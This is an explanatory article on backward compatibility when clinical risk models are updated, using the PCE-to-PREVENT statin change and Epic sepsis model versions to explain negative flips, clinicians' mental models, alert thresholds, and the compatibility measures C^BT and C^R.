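# Backward compatibility when updating clinical risk prediction models

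## What a risk model update changes, and how a better model can make new mistakes

A clinical risk model is a formula or algorithm that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease or to suffer a later event such as death in hospital, readmission or sepsis (organ failure caused by infection). Hospitals build these models into their record systems, and guideline bodies write them into treatment recommendations. An update replaces the model in use (the old model) with another (the new model), whether it changes one constant in the formula or retrains the whole model. The new model is normally more accurate overall, but it can be wrong about patients whom the old model got right. These new errors can cause problems for clinicians and software that have adapted to the old model's outputs. Backward compatibility is the degree to which the new model stays right where the old model was right.

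### What goes in and what comes out

A risk model's inputs are facts about the patient at the time of prediction. The Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), a standard US tool for preventing heart disease since 2013, use nine: age, sex, race, smoking, systolic blood pressure, treatment for hypertension, diabetes, and two cholesterol measurements. They estimate the probability of a heart attack, stroke or coronary death within ten years. Hospital models tend to use more data and run more often. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems. The model uses diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications, and during the study it scored every adult in the hospital from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

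Clinicians use such outputs in two ways. One is to compare the risk with a threshold, the level above which they flag or treat a patient. The 2013 US guideline, for example, recommended a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for patients with a ten-year risk of 7.5% or more. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* that a threshold turns a model into a decision rule. A patient can be called correctly classified only if there is a threshold, and the term means that the patient was flagged and later had the outcome, or was not flagged and did not have it.

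The alternative is to rank patients by risk and start at the top. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives the example of an emergency department that sorts its patients by continuous risk. A nursing team with time for ten extra checks also uses a ranking when it picks the ten patients with the highest scores. Both uses produce an alert list, the set of patients flagged at a given moment.

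An update can affect the two uses very differently. If the new model halves every patient's risk, the ranking stays the same, but far fewer patients cross a fixed threshold. Something similar happened in US cardiology after 2023, when the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations, which give much lower risks than their predecessor, the PCE. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* compared the two in primary care patients at Vanderbilt, where the mean ten-year risk fell from 7.5% to 3.6%. Among the 36,430 patients not already on statins, eligibility dropped by 78.2%. The 2026 US guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered the statin threshold to 5% at the same time.

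### AUROC, calibration and drift

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a patient who has the outcome a higher risk than a patient who does not. To compute it, an evaluator pairs every patient who had the outcome with every patient who did not and finds the fraction of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Five patients with the outcome and six without it make 30 pairs, so a model that ranks 26 of them correctly has an AUROC of 26/30, or 0.87. Random ranking gives 0.5.

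Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model with an AUROC of 0.9 that adds ten percentage points to the risk of every low-risk patient. A patient whose true risk is 0.1% then gets a prediction of 10.1%, and a clinic that intervenes at 10% treats that patient unnecessarily. A well-calibrated model with an AUROC of only 0.78 would have avoided this treatment. The Epic score is a milder example of poor calibration. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 did not equate to a 60% risk of sepsis, so a nurse could use the score to rank patients but not as a probability.

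Drift is change over time in patients, care or data that makes a fixed model less accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, using data from 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, mortality had fallen to 2.8% but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. Calibration usually worsens first, as it did here. A model can also cause its own drift if its alerts lead to treatment that prevents some of the deaths it predicted.

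### Why hospitals update models, and how seldom they report it

Drift is the standard reason to update a model, but there are others. The PCE overestimated risk in most patients and used data from about 25,000 people in older cohorts, compared with roughly 3 million people for PREVENT. Researchers updated PREDICT, a model of survival after breast cancer surgery, to add new tumour markers. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center updates its prostate cancer models every year.

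Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that several health systems found that version 1 ranked patients poorly and was poorly calibrated. One likely cause was that it used antibiotics as a predictor, since a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects infection already. Epic replaced it with version 2 in 2022.

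The research literature contains few such histories. Saelmans and colleagues searched for publications from 2010 to the start of 2024 that described a prognostic model in clinical use, and found 37, covering 56 models. Developers had updated seven of the 56 models, or 13%. They recalibrated four of the seven, adjusting the level or spread of the risks without changing the predictor weights. They removed predictors from two, and the publication on the seventh did not name the method. The publications gave the time between development and update for only one model, which was updated after two years.

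The true rate is probably higher than 13%, because papers announcing a model's launch tend to appear before its first update is due. Even so, anyone planning an update has little published experience to draw on, and one update can affect hundreds of hospitals. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running version 2 of the Epic model, and more than 100 organisations had yet to replace version 1.

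### Forty new errors among 1,000 patients

Suppose an old model classifies 850 of 1,000 patients correctly and a new model classifies 880 correctly. Suppose also that the new model corrects 70 of the old model's errors but makes 40 errors that the old model did not make, for a net reduction of 30. Most committees would approve the new model on the net reduction alone, which does not show the 40 new errors.

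| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Old model wrong | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

A flip is a change in a patient's classification between the two models, for better or worse. Here 110 patients flip. The 40 flips from right to wrong are new errors, which *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, calls negative flips. They make up a third of all errors after the update.

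Accuracy depends only on the total number of correct predictions, 850 for the old model and 880 for the new one. The new model could reach 880 by correcting 30 old errors and making no new ones, by correcting all 150 old errors and making 120 new ones, or by anything in between that corrects 30 more errors than it introduces.

Accuracy, AUROC and calibration can all stay the same when an update introduces new errors. Suppose two patients will both die, and a model flags anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. The old model gives the first patient a risk of 30% and the second 5%. The new model swaps these two predictions and leaves all others unchanged, so it misses the first patient, whom the old model flagged. Accuracy is unchanged because each model flags one of the two patients. AUROC is unchanged because the two have traded places in the ranking and are compared with the same survivors.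 Calibration is unchanged because one patient who dies has replaced another in each risk group. All three measures are calculated for each model separately, so they don't show whether the new model misclassifies patients the old one classified correctly.

In practice, performance measures often improve even when an updated model makes new mistakes. Ötles and colleagues give an example with 11 patients in which accuracy rises from 9/11 to 10/11 and AUROC from 26/30 to 28/30. The new model still misclassifies one of the nine patients the old model classified correctly.

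Epic's replacement of its sepsis model shows that the usual performance figures can leave the number of new errors largely unknown. Wong and colleagues calculated both versions' scores for the same patients at four US health systems. Version 2 was better on every measure at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. They set each version's threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, which had 1,345 cases, each version therefore caught about 807 and missed about 538. The number of patients whom version 1 caught and version 2 missed could be anywhere between zero and 538, and neither AUROC nor sensitivity narrows that range. Version 2 still raised fewer false alarms for the same number of cases caught, but a hospital that wants to know about the new errors has to count them separately. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues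 (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, complain that developers generally judge updates on aggregate performance alone.

### The same table for a real update

For the switch from the PCE to PREVENT, published counts allow the full table. Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, applied the old equations with the 7.5% threshold and the new ones with the 5% threshold to 6,098 adults in a long-running US cohort study. Over a median of ten years, 366 of them had a heart attack, stroke or coronary death. Count a classification as right if a person with an event had qualified for a statin, or a person without one had not, and their figures give this:

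| | PREVENT, 5% threshold: right | PREVENT, 5% threshold: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCE, 7.5% threshold: right | 2,766 | 228 | 2,994 |
| PCE, 7.5% threshold: wrong | 493 | 2,611 | 3,104 |
| Total | 3,259 | 2,839 | 6,098 |

By the standard measures, the update improved calibration and left the model's ability to rank patients by risk almost unchanged. The C-statistic, a form of AUROC suited to follow-up studies, was 0.730 for the PCE and 0.727 for PREVENT. Observed events were only 50–64% of the number the PCE predicted, depending on the risk category, and 81–115% of the number PREVENT predicted. PREVENT made 265 more correct classifications than the PCE.

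The 228 new errors are of two kinds, with very different consequences. In 203 cases, a person newly qualified for a statin but had no event. The other 25 people lost their recommendation and went on to have an event, while only 12 people who had an event gained a recommendation. Of the 366 people who had an event, the old rule recommended a statin for 313 and the new rule for 300. The overall gain came from the 481 people who lost a recommendation and had no event.

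"Wrong" is a harsh word for some of these decisions, because most people treated at 5% risk are expected to stay well. This is why the cell where both rules are wrong is so large. The threshold changed along with the equations, so the table describes the whole guideline change, not PREVENT alone. Many participants also started statins during the study, which may have prevented some events. Data from this cohort helped to build PREVENT, which may make it look better here than it would in other data.

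*PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral*, a Brazilian study, compared the two sets of equations using fixed risk thresholds. They detected coronary artery calcium about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.79, but 30% of participants changed risk category, nearly all of them to a lower one.

An updated model can make new errors even if nothing went wrong in its development. PREVENT leaves out race and adds kidney function, so two people with the same PCE risk can fall on opposite sides of the new threshold. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) also point out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that the usual training objective compares the new model's predictions with the true outcomes, without reference to any earlier version. If two candidates are equally accurate, the objective doesn't favor the one that stays correct where the old model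 was correct.

### Where the term comes from

In software, a new version of a program is backward compatible if other programs written for the old version still work with it. Under *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a public convention for numbering releases, a compatible bug fix raises the last of three numbers, a compatible new function raises the middle one, and a change that breaks compatibility raises the first. Developers who rely on the program can then tell from the number alone whether an upgrade is likely to break their own code.

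Bansal and colleagues applied the idea to AI systems that advise people. They call an update fully compatible if the new model gives the correct recommendation in every case where the old model did. The definition doesn't cover cases the old model got wrong. In the 1,000-patient example, the 70 corrections are like bug fixes and the 40 new errors are like breaking changes.

The analogy with software is imperfect because a new risk model can break what people and systems relied on without causing a technical failure. If the model accepts the same inputs and returns a number in the same range, every connected system can keep running, and a patient can drop off the alert list without an error message.

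Statistical models can also rarely be fully compatible with the models they replace, as Bansal and colleagues concede, so compatibility between risk models is a matter of degree. Where clinicians use a threshold, it depends on how many of the patients classified correctly by the old model are also classified correctly by the new one. Where they use a ranking, it depends on how many of the patient pairs ordered correctly by the old model are also ordered correctly by the new one. Both versions can be expressed as a score, but a high score is no reason to update, because a hospital that keeps its old model has perfect compatibility and still has all 150 of the old errors.

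## Why clinicians and hospital systems depend on consistent outputs

After a few months with a risk model, hospital staff learn which of its outputs to act on at once and which to check first. The hospital also sets its thresholds, alert rules and staffing to suit those outputs. If an update changes the outputs, staff may misjudge which ones to check, and the hospital's settings may no longer suit the model.

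### How a doctor learns when to trust a model

Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict whether patients will be readmitted after discharge. Patients at high risk can join a support programme, which is expensive but makes readmission less likely. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

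During that year, the doctor developed a mental model, a learned sense of when to trust the system. Bansal and colleagues represent it as a function that labels each case "trust" or "don't trust." Real mental models are rougher because people build them from limited experience.

A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the old model made 50 errors per 1,000 patients, all on younger patients, whose predictions the doctor double-checks. The new model makes only 20, all on elderly patients, whose predictions the doctor accepts. If the doctor caught 40 of the 50 old errors, 10 wrong decisions got through before the update and 20 get through after it. The update reduces wrong decisions only if the doctor had been catching fewer than 30 of the old errors.

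The harm from a new error therefore depends on whether the user would have checked that prediction. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user if the new model is right in every case where the old model was right and the user trusted it. A developer with hundreds of users can hardly track what each one trusts, so full compatibility, which doesn't depend on the user, is the more practical aim.

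Some users also learn what particular scores mean. *Updating Clinical Risk Models While Maintaining User Trust* (2023), a plain-language summary of Ötles, Denton and Wiens's work on rank-based compatibility, notes that intensive care doctors may use risk scores directly, without a threshold. A doctor who knows what sort of patient usually scores 40 will misjudge patients after an update that shifts every score, even if the ranking stays the same.

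### An experiment with an update at the halfway point

To measure how an update affects decisions, Bansal and colleagues built a web game and hired people who do small paid tasks online to play it. Each worker judged whether 150 box-like objects were defective, with help from an AI assistant called Marvin. The worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The game showed the result after every decision.

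Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. At that accuracy, a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), the same as a worker who always pressed "compute". The only way to make money was to learn which objects Marvin got wrong. Its errors followed a rule based on visible features. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square. A worker who discovered this could compute the blue squares, accept everything else and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

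After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% in one of three ways. For one group, the update left the rule for Marvin's errors unchanged. A second group received a compatible update, which narrowed the rule (for example, from blue squares to small blue squares) so that Marvin made no new errors. A third group received an incompatible update, whose new rule covered some objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly.

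Compatible updates improved the joint performance of workers and the AI. After the incompatible update, workers did worse than they would have with the original, less accurate AI, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Performance dropped at the switch and later stabilised.

The payoffs help to explain the drop. They imply these average earnings for a worker who had fully learned the blue-square rule:

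| Update | Cents per object while still using the old rule | Cents per object after learning the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | n/a |
| Compatible | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Incompatible, with no errors left on blue squares | 0.2 | 3.4 |

Workers who don't notice a compatible update lose no earnings, but after the incompatible update in the last row they lose almost all their earnings until they recognize the new pattern.

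The task was artificial and the study did not involve clinicians. The researchers generated the correct answers at random so that no player could become good at the task itself. This isolated the effect of learning about Marvin, but it also removed the clinical judgement that might let a doctor spot a bad recommendation. The game also offered a perfect fallback and instant feedback, whereas a doctor who sends a patient home may hear about a readmission weeks later or not at all. Slow feedback could leave clinicians with mental models too vague for an update to disrupt much, or it could make them take far longer to recover. The experiment shows convincingly that a more accurate model can make a team worse, but hospitals can't use it to predict how large the drop would be or how long it would last.

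### Whether users notice an update

Users who don't realise that a model has changed have little reason to start relearning. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people online to match faces in photographs from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, and for each one the software chose between two commercial facial recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, without telling them which. The newer model found 76% of the correct matches and the older one found 54%. After each search, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous one. They were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't.

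Nearly every search used a different photograph, so participants had to work out whether a difference in results came from the model or the photograph. Clinicians have a similar problem because they rarely see the same patient scored by both versions of a model.

Telling people about an update doesn't necessarily make them careful. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a software agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, then compared the original agent with an updated one. The researchers warned them that updates could make the agent worse, but participants still tended to assume that their feedback had helped. They judged updates more accurately after watching both agents in a situation where their performance differed most. Because their own feedback had prompted the updates, participants may have been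 more optimistic than a nurse would be about a vendor's new release.

An update can also change the reasons a system gives for its advice. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested this separately from changes in the advice itself. In their first experiment, 361 crowd workers judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, helped by an AI that made a prediction and highlighted the two features that contributed most to it. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. Everyone received the same predictions for the next 15 mushrooms, but the highlighted features stayed the same for one group, changed partly for another and changed almost completely for a third. Participants could perceive the change, but it had no reliable effect on how often they followed the advice. A second experiment used loan defaults, about which most people have some common-sense knowledge. Participants'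 stated trust and satisfaction shifted according to how well the new explanations matched what they already believed.

The mushroom experiment also suggests that accurate mental models are hard to form. The AI's predictions for the first 15 mushrooms repeated three simple patterns, but only 98 of the 361 participants could answer all three questions about them. Among these 98, people who perceived a bigger change in the explanations were more likely to think the AI had become more accurate, although every group had received the same predictions.

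The participants in all three studies were members of the public, and experienced clinicians may be better at noticing when a prediction looks wrong. Even so, a hospital would be unwise to assume that its staff will notice an unannounced update or be cautious after an announced one.

### Thresholds and the work that follows an alert

Hospitals also depend on consistent outputs for reasons unrelated to trust. In the face-matching study, Mohanty and colleagues used the same confidence threshold, 0.50, for both models. The old model returned an average of 378 candidates per search and the new one returned 20. The shorter lists were better, but they would still disrupt any procedure designed around the longer ones.

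Hospital staff have to answer an alert when a patient's risk score crosses a threshold, so the number of alerts can change quickly when scores shift. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% even though hospitals had cut their patient numbers by 35%, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. The model had not changed, but the hospitals had cancelled elective surgeries, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. A new model can shift scores just as abruptly.

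Michigan Medicine was using an alert threshold of 6 at the time, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model has the same 0–100 scale as version 1, so a hospital could switch versions and leave its threshold where it was. That would be a mistake. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for the initial evaluation of version 2, with each health system then choosing its own. Wong and colleagues found the score at which version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases at each of four health systems:

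| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Patients flagged per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 8 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 4 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 5 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 4 |

A threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three. At Michigan, even the threshold of 14 would have flagged about 50 patients a day.

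Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. A threshold of 9, one of those they considered, would have flagged about 42,000 of 198,494 hospital visits (21%), and only one in nine of these involved sepsis. A threshold of 6, carried over from version 1, would have flagged even more.

Even after resetting the threshold, a hospital that switches to version 2 can't keep both the number of alerts and the share of cases it catches the same. When Wong and colleagues set both versions to catch 60% of cases, version 1 flagged between 7 and 14 patients for every case it caught, depending on the health system, and version 2 flagged between 4 and 8. The hospital can catch the same share of cases with fewer alerts, or catch more cases with the same number of alerts. Its choice affects how many nurses it needs to answer alerts.

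### Guidelines, stored scores and other software

A national guideline has the same problem on a larger scale. The PREVENT equations appeared in 2023, but the guideline with a matching statin threshold did not appear until 2026. A clinic that adopted the equations in between and kept the old threshold could have seen a fall in statin eligibility like the one at Vanderbilt.

Scores stored in patients' records also become hard to compare. A patient with a PCE score from 2022 and a PREVENT score from 2026 might appear to have halved their risk when only the formula had changed. In hospital, the model can change during a single stay. The median patient at Michigan received 93 scores from version 2, and if the switch from version 1 happened partway through a stay, the patient's score could suddenly rise or fall while their condition was stable.

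Other software may use the scores too. A hospital might have a rule that silences repeat alerts for eight hours, a screen that colours patients red above a certain score, or another risk model that takes the score as an input. Staff chose the settings for these to suit the old scores. The other risk model is probably the easiest to overlook. Its developers used the old model's outputs to estimate how much weight to give the score. That weight no longer fits after the update, but the model will keep producing plausible numbers.

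### Update opacity and the double-standard objection

A clinician who notices that a new model treats similar patients differently will want to know why. The philosopher Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that there is often no way to find out. He uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot tell, by inspecting a system, why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

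Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After the developer updates the system, it gives a different diagnosis for another patient who is identical in every relevant respect. The doctor already had to weigh the system's output against their own judgement, and now must also weigh the two versions against each other. The newer version may be wrong about this patient, but the doctor can't examine the reasoning behind either output. Hatherley expects some doctors to defer to the new version out of mental exhaustion or because it is newer. He also expects opacity to slow relearning, which would prolong the kind of drop that Bansal and colleagues observed.

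The doctor cannot simply trust whichever version is more reliable, because reliability depends on the group of patients one looks at. Hatherley makes this point against a similar proposal for disagreements between doctors and AI systems. In the readmission example, the new model is more reliable overall but less reliable for elderly patients, so the overall figure is a poor guide when the patient is 80.

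The type of model affects how hard it is to explain a change in a patient's score. Version 1 of the Epic model was a form of logistic regression, with a fixed weight for each predictor. Version 2 combines many decision trees and uses 66 features, so the cause of a change is much harder to trace. By contrast, anyone with the PCE and PREVENT formulas can calculate a patient's risk with both and see which terms account for the difference.

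Opacity can also arise between hospitals if each one updates its own copy of a system with local data. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had all tuned version 2 on their own patients. A score of 20 is above the 60% threshold at Michigan and well below it at Emory, so a doctor who moves from one to the other has to relearn what looks like the same product.

Hatherley argues that unexplained changes cause trouble whether they come from people or software. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, frequent and unexplained changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. He is answering the objection that software is being held to a stricter standard than people. Doctors change their practice without explaining it to colleagues, and many follow revised guidelines without knowing the reasons for the revisions. He still thinks AI systems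 are a greater concern, because a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind and human expertise is more stable. Small changes to a system's training data, or even to the order of the data, can alter its outputs dramatically. A single system can also affect far more decisions than a single doctor.

This reply is more convincing about colleagues than about guidelines. Doctors can't ask a guideline questions either, and the statin guideline affects more people than most hospital models do. The main difference is that a guideline committee normally publishes its reasons, so a doctor can look up why a threshold moved. Model developers could do something similar, but Hatherley doubts that general summaries of an update would help much with individual patients and warns that they could add to clinicians' mental load.

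### When old habits are not worth keeping

The case for consistency has limits. At the health system where alerts from version 1 of the Epic sepsis model were least reliable, about 93% of the patients it flagged at the 60% threshold did not have sepsis. Staff who had learned to ignore the alerts had an accurate mental model of how version 1 performed. Designing version 2 to preserve that habit would make no sense, because staff needed to lose it when the new version arrived.

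Backward compatibility concerns only patients whom the old model classified correctly, and even some of those classifications may not be worth keeping. Some of version 1's correct alerts probably came only after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. If version 2 misses one of these patients, the miss counts as a new error but may do little harm.

Users can also relearn after an update, as the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game did within the next 75 objects. Clinicians can learn about a model quickly if someone teaches them. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* tested how well 20 physicians, most of them radiologists, from seven Dutch hospitals understood an AI system for assessing lung nodules. Their average score rose from 5.7 to 8.6 after a short introduction. The study did not involve an update, though, and replacing an established habit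 may be harder than learning about a system for the first time. Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining users is always practical, because updates may be too frequent or change too many things at once, and developers often cannot summarise the changes in terms that people can understand.

Whether relearning is worthwhile depends on how much better the new model is and how long it will stay in use. In the worst case in the game, each decision made with the outdated rule earned 3 cents less than it would have without the update. Once the worker had learned the new rule, the better model earned only 0.2 cents more per object than the old one, so it took 15 further decisions to make up for each of those early ones. A large improvement that lasts for years, like the one from version 1 to version 2 of the Epic model, can easily make up for such early losses. For small annual updates, the case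 for avoiding new errors is much stronger, because users may barely have adjusted to one version before the next arrives.

Even after clinicians have learned to interpret the new outputs, someone at the hospital still has to find and change by hand every alert rule, stored score and piece of software that depends on the old outputs.

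## Measuring which correct predictions an update breaks

Before anyone uses the new model, an evaluator can run it and the old model on the same past patients and compare both sets of predictions with what happened, to find which correct predictions the update would break. Neither model should have been trained on these patients, because models tend to look better on their training data.

### Correct classifications that survive the update

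Where staff act on a threshold, the first measure to compute is backwards trust compatibility, or C^BT. Bansal and colleagues proposed it as their "compatibility score":

C^BT = (patients both models classify correctly) / (patients the old model classifies correctly)

In the 1,000-patient example, the old model is right about 850 patients. The new model is also right about 810 of them and wrong about the other 40, so C^BT is 810/850, or 0.953. C^BT depends on the direction of the update. The new model is right about 880 patients, so switching from it back to the old model would give 810/880, or 0.920.

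A score of 0.953 sounds high, but for these two models it could never have been low. The old model is right about 850 patients and the new one about 880. With only 1,000 patients, the two groups must share at least 850 + 880 − 1,000 = 730. The lowest possible C^BT is therefore 730/850, or 0.859. In general:

lowest possible C^BT = (old accuracy + new accuracy − 1) / old accuracy

In the example, the score can range from 0.859 to 1, and the update made 40 of a possible 120 new errors.

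The score can be compared with what it would be if the two models' errors were unrelated. The new model is wrong for 12% of all patients, so it would also be wrong for 12% of the 850, which gives 102 new errors and a C^BT of 0.88. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, used this comparison to build a measure for image classifiers. They first divide the new errors by all cases to get the negative flip rate, here 40/1,000 or 4%. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) notes that this rate can't exceed the new model's error rate, so it is always small when the new model is accurate. Yan and colleagues therefore divide it by the rate expected from unrelated errors, which gives 40/102, or 0.39, in the example. When they trained one image classifier twice on the same data, they got 0.30.

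Taking these reference points into account can change which of two updates looks more compatible. For the statin guideline change, the published counts give a C^BT of 2,766/2,994, or 0.924, which is lower than the 0.953 in the example. But the two statin rules were right about only 49% and 53% of people, so the score could have been as low as 0.05, and it would have been 0.53 if the rules' errors were unrelated. The new statin rule made 16% of the new errors expected by chance, compared with 39% in the example, so the statin update was more compatible given what the accuracies allowed.

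Bansal and colleagues reported a much lower score. They trained one logistic regression to predict death in hospital on 200 examples and another on 5,000. AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but C^BT averaged only 0.40 over 500 runs. With small neural networks, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.84 and C^BT averaged 0.76. The formula for the floor implies that a pair of models can score as low as 0.40 only if at least one of them misclassifies 37.5% of patients or more. Poor accuracy at the threshold, which AUROC does not measure, probably explains part of the low score. A new model's predictions are also likely to differ from those of an old model trained on only 200 examples.

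### Both thresholds affect the score

C^BT depends on the threshold the evaluator sets for each model. Ötles and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both rank patients perfectly, placing everyone who has the outcome above everyone who does not. C^BT is 1/2, 3/4 or 1, depending only on the new model's threshold. More extreme thresholds can reduce it to zero. This happens when the old model's threshold is so high that it flags nobody and the new model's is so low that it flags everybody. The old model is then right only about patients without the outcome, and the new model only about patients with it, so no patient is classified correctly by both, however good the models are.

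The score is therefore meaningful only for the pair of thresholds the hospital will use. If an evaluator applies the old threshold to a new model that predicts lower risks, the score will mostly measure the change in scale.

Computing C^BT at many thresholds doesn't solve this problem well when the outcome is rare. Ötles and colleagues tested this approach on models that predict death in intensive care. They varied the thresholds of both the original and updated models and, for each combination, picked the candidate update with the highest C^BT. Many of the combinations at which both models were reasonably accurate gave scores above 0.9. Scores below 0.5 appeared only at extreme thresholds. Most intensive care patients survive, and most models correctly leave the majority of survivors unflagged, so the score stays high across a wide range of thresholds.

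### Compatibility of a ranking

Rank-based compatibility (C^R) does not require a threshold. Ötles and colleagues define it over the patient pairs used to calculate AUROC, each with one patient who had the outcome and one who did not.

C^R = (pairs both models order correctly) / (pairs the old model orders correctly)

Since AUROC is the share of all pairs that a model orders correctly, the two AUROCs are the totals of a four-cell table:

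| | New model orders correctly | New model orders incorrectly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model orders correctly | Both correct | Newly misordered | Old AUROC |
| Old model orders incorrectly | Corrected | Both incorrect | 1 − old AUROC |
| Total | New AUROC | 1 − new AUROC | 1 |

C^R is the "both correct" cell divided by the old AUROC. It has a floor for the same reason as C^BT:

lowest possible C^R = (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC

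If AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.84, for example, C^R must be at least 0.64/0.80 = 0.80. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, C^R would roughly equal the new model's AUROC.

The formula counts a pair with tied risks as incorrectly ordered, but most software counts it as half correct when computing AUROC. Ties are common when a model gives whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and the table will not add up unless the evaluator uses the same rule throughout.

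The 11-patient example of Ötles and colleagues shows how the two measures can differ for a single update. The researchers set each model's threshold to maximise its accuracy. The counts are as follows:

| | Patients | Patient pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 8 | 25 |
| Only the old model right | 1 | 1 |
| Only the new model right | 2 | 3 |
| Neither right | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 30 |

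C^BT is 8/9, or 0.889, and C^R is 25/26, or 0.962. These values differ more than the small gap suggests, because C^BT is at its lowest possible value given the models' accuracies. The old model classified nine patients correctly and the new one ten, so both must have classified at least eight of the same patients correctly. The lowest possible C^R is 24/26, which puts 25/26 halfway between the worst possible value and a perfect one.

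C^BT is at its minimum because the new model corrected both of the old model's errors. It classified only one more patient correctly overall, so it must also have made one new error. A low score can therefore occur even when an update corrects all of the old model's errors.

### Alerts at a fixed cut-off and rankings for scarce attention

C^BT suits a system that sends an alert when a patient's risk crosses a set threshold, as many sepsis systems do. Staff remember which patients the system flagged correctly, and C^BT measures how many of those classifications remain correct after an update. C^R suits decisions where the threshold varies. Ötles and colleagues give the examples of hospital admission, which depends partly on how crowded the emergency department is, and surgery, which surgeons recommend at different levels of risk. When there are many possible thresholds, one C^R is more practical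 than a separate C^BT for each.

They also suggest C^R for tools that estimate cardiovascular risk. This is reasonable if doctors use the estimates to compare patients, but less so where a guideline ties treatment to a fixed risk threshold, as with statins. For example, halving every patient's estimated risk leaves C^R at exactly 1, even if most patients lose their treatment recommendation.

A short alert list falls between the two cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, which makes 47,500 pairs, and the old model orders 38,000 of them correctly. A nursing team checks the ten patients with the highest risks. After the update, a patient who will have the outcome drops from 8th place to 15th because seven patients without the outcome move ahead. Only seven pairs have changed, so C^R is 37,993/38,000, or 0.9998, but the team no longer checks that patient. For a list of fixed length,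 the evaluator can instead compute C^BT with each model's threshold set just below its tenth-highest risk.

### Old errors corrected

A copy of the old model scores 1 on both C^BT and C^R without correcting any errors, so anyone who reports compatibility should also report the share of the old model's errors that the new model corrects. In the 1,000-patient example, this share is 70 of 150, or 0.467. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for patient pairs as the share of the old model's misordered pairs that the new model orders correctly. In the 11-patient example, this share is three of four.

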